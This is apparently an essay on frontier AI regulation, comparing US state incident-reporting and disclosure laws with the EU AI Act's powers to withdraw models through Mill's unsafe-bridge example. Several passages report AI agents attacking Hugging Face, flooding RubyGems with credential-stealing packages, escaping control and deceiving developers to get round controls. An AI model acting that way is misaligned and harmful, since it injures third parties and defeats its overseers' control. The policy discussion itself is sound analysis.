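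The evaluators should be competent to run such a test, their pay should not depend on the result, and they should record their method in enough detail for somebody else to check it. The developer, like the carpenter who has just repaired the bridge, may well know more than any official, so an authority should hear the developer's evidence before deciding. But the developer also profits from a favourable result, which is a good reason not to let it make the final decision.

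The strength of the evidence an authority needs should depend on what it wants to do with that evidence. The three state laws use the standard of a "foreseeable and material risk", which is weaker than Mill's "ascertained", but they mostly require developers to assess and report. They would need a more demanding standard if they allowed officials to withdraw a model that hospitals were already using.

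### Warning

A warning is enough for Mill's informed traveller because he can decide not to cross. Frontier AI laws require many warnings, but few of them reach people in that position.

All three states require a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety but may not make materially false statements about the danger.

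A hospital choosing between two models could use these reports to pick the safer one. The reports help a patient in that hospital less, because a criminal may attack its computers with a model that neither she nor the hospital has ever used. If she reads the developer's report, she will know more about the danger but still be exposed to it. The notices required by companion-chatbot laws at least reach the person deciding whether to keep using the chatbot.

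Published reports can help her indirectly. The hospital's engineers might repair a weakness, or a researcher might notice that the developer skipped an important test. But this help depends on other people acting, so reports can't replace measures that protect her directly.

Notices about accidents go to officials rather than to the public. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Their reporting rules don't require it to warn the people in danger, although other laws may.

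The states exempt these notices from public-records laws. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This is like the coach driver reporting a cracked bridge to the county while a family picnicking underneath has to wait for the county's yearly statistics. Keeping the notices secret is defensible only if the officials who receive them act to protect the people at risk.

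Many incidents would not require even a confidential report. LawAI notes that three of California's four categories of reportable incident apply only after serious harm. Theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer may find hard to judge.

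An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore often not have to be reported. Even if California's rule had covered it, OpenAI could have waited until August 4, 15 days after it traced the attack to its own agents on July 20. The 72-hour rule would have moved the deadline up to July 23, but even by then the attack was over.

OpenAI reported that attack to the EU's AI Office. But LawAI says OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The EU reporting duty depends on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for AI systems rather than the models inside them. The definition includes serious harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they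 do not bind courts or companies. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

Late notices can still help an authority decide what to inspect next. Mill thought the law could treat a man differently after he was convicted of drunken violence. Similarly, a developer whose agents have escaped three times deserves closer attention than one with no such record. LawAI proposes that California require reports whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would also require reports of near misses, so officials would hear about a weakness before it caused harm.

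### Stopping

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and someone officials can contact, so the requirement is more like registration than a safety licence. New York can charge $1,000 for each day without one, on top of any other penalties. A full year would cost $365,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to need a statement.

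The EU has the power to stop a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk (ai-act-law.eu). Because the dialogue is optional, the Commission can skip it in an emergency. This is close to Mill's rule that the officer should talk before acting unless there is no time.

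Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This test does not apply to restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", although one would expect harsher measures to require stronger evidence. The Commission could meet that expectation by publishing its findings and explaining why a milder measure would not work.

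Article 93 is also about supplying a model to others, whereas the Hugging Face attack happened during a company's own tests. Taking a model off the market would protect people from what customers do with it, but would not by itself stop the developer from running an unsafe experiment. Similarly, an officer who could only forbid coaches to sell tickets could not stop a driver from testing the bridge with an empty coach while people picnicked underneath.

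Mill's example is most useful for deciding how long a stop should last. Suppose the Commission restricts a model for six weeks so that experts can find out whether its guardrails prevent attacks on hospitals. If the experts finish in four weeks and find that the guardrails work, the Commission no longer has that reason for the restriction and should lift it. If the guardrails fail, the Commission may keep the model off the market until the developer repairs them, but its reason is now a known danger rather than the need to investigate.

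Unlike Mill's traveller, the developer can't end this delay by showing that it understands the danger, because the patients' safety depends on the guardrails. If the tests are inconclusive, the Commission can extend them where more testing would help, or argue openly that the remaining risk to other people outweighs the loss to the developer and its customers. It shouldn't renew a six-week restriction indefinitely on the ground that it is still investigating.

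### A liberal disagreement

A liberal can distrust regulation and still support laws of this kind. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic pricing and efforts to pause or ban AI development. But in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* he makes an exception for catastrophic risk.

Ball gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, and protecting people from large-scale attack is one of the main purposes of a state. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. If a criminal used Anthropic's model to do $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion could pay at most 16 cents for each dollar lost. Finally, Ball expects the security agencies to take an interest in powerful models whatever liberals think. He fears they will try to keep frontier AI for themselves unless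 somebody limits their role early, so he wants private institutions to stand between the state and the developers.

The first three reasons fit well under Mill's second maxim. The last reflects Mill's fear of preventive power, though it is a prediction about how governments behave. Ball's exception covers only catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, while the state laws also cover models that attack someone without human direction or escape control. The victims have consented to neither, so the difference hardly matters for them.

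Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* finds a dilemma in Ball's position. Classical liberals want the state to leave companies alone because they fear grand schemes imposed from above. But some AI companies expect their products to transform society, and Compact says many in the industry believe they are building an instrument of world government. Leaving these companies alone could then produce the kind of scheme classical liberals fear.

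Ball replied that he does not think a single world power is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which he said was often "done to" people but turned out well. His reply is a reasonable answer to the prediction about world government, but a good outcome does not show that the people who bore the risks had agreed to them. Compact's dilemma is mainly a problem for someone who would never interfere with AI companies. Ball can avoid part of it by saying that a private company has no more right than a government to endanger people without their consent.

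Other liberals think Ball concedes too much. Ball says most libertarians deny that catastrophic risks from AI exist or play them down. One reader of his essay objected that reviewing models before any catastrophic incident would mean regulating a harm that the government merely presumes. The reader also thought markets already encourage safety, because investors and insurers offer better terms to careful companies.

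The objection applies well to an official who has only a theory. It is weaker if competent evaluators have shown that a particular model can break into well-defended hospitals and that its guardrails often fail, because the official is acting on a finding about that model. Investors and insurers may well reward care, but a company's shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much damage other people suffer.

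Ball's opposition to pauses and bans leaves open what an official should do when a model fails its inspection. He could consistently support keeping that one model off the market until its developer fixed it, just as an official can close one unsafe bridge without closing every road. If he opposed even that, inspectors could tell the public exactly how dangerous the model was but could not stop the developer from releasing it immediately.
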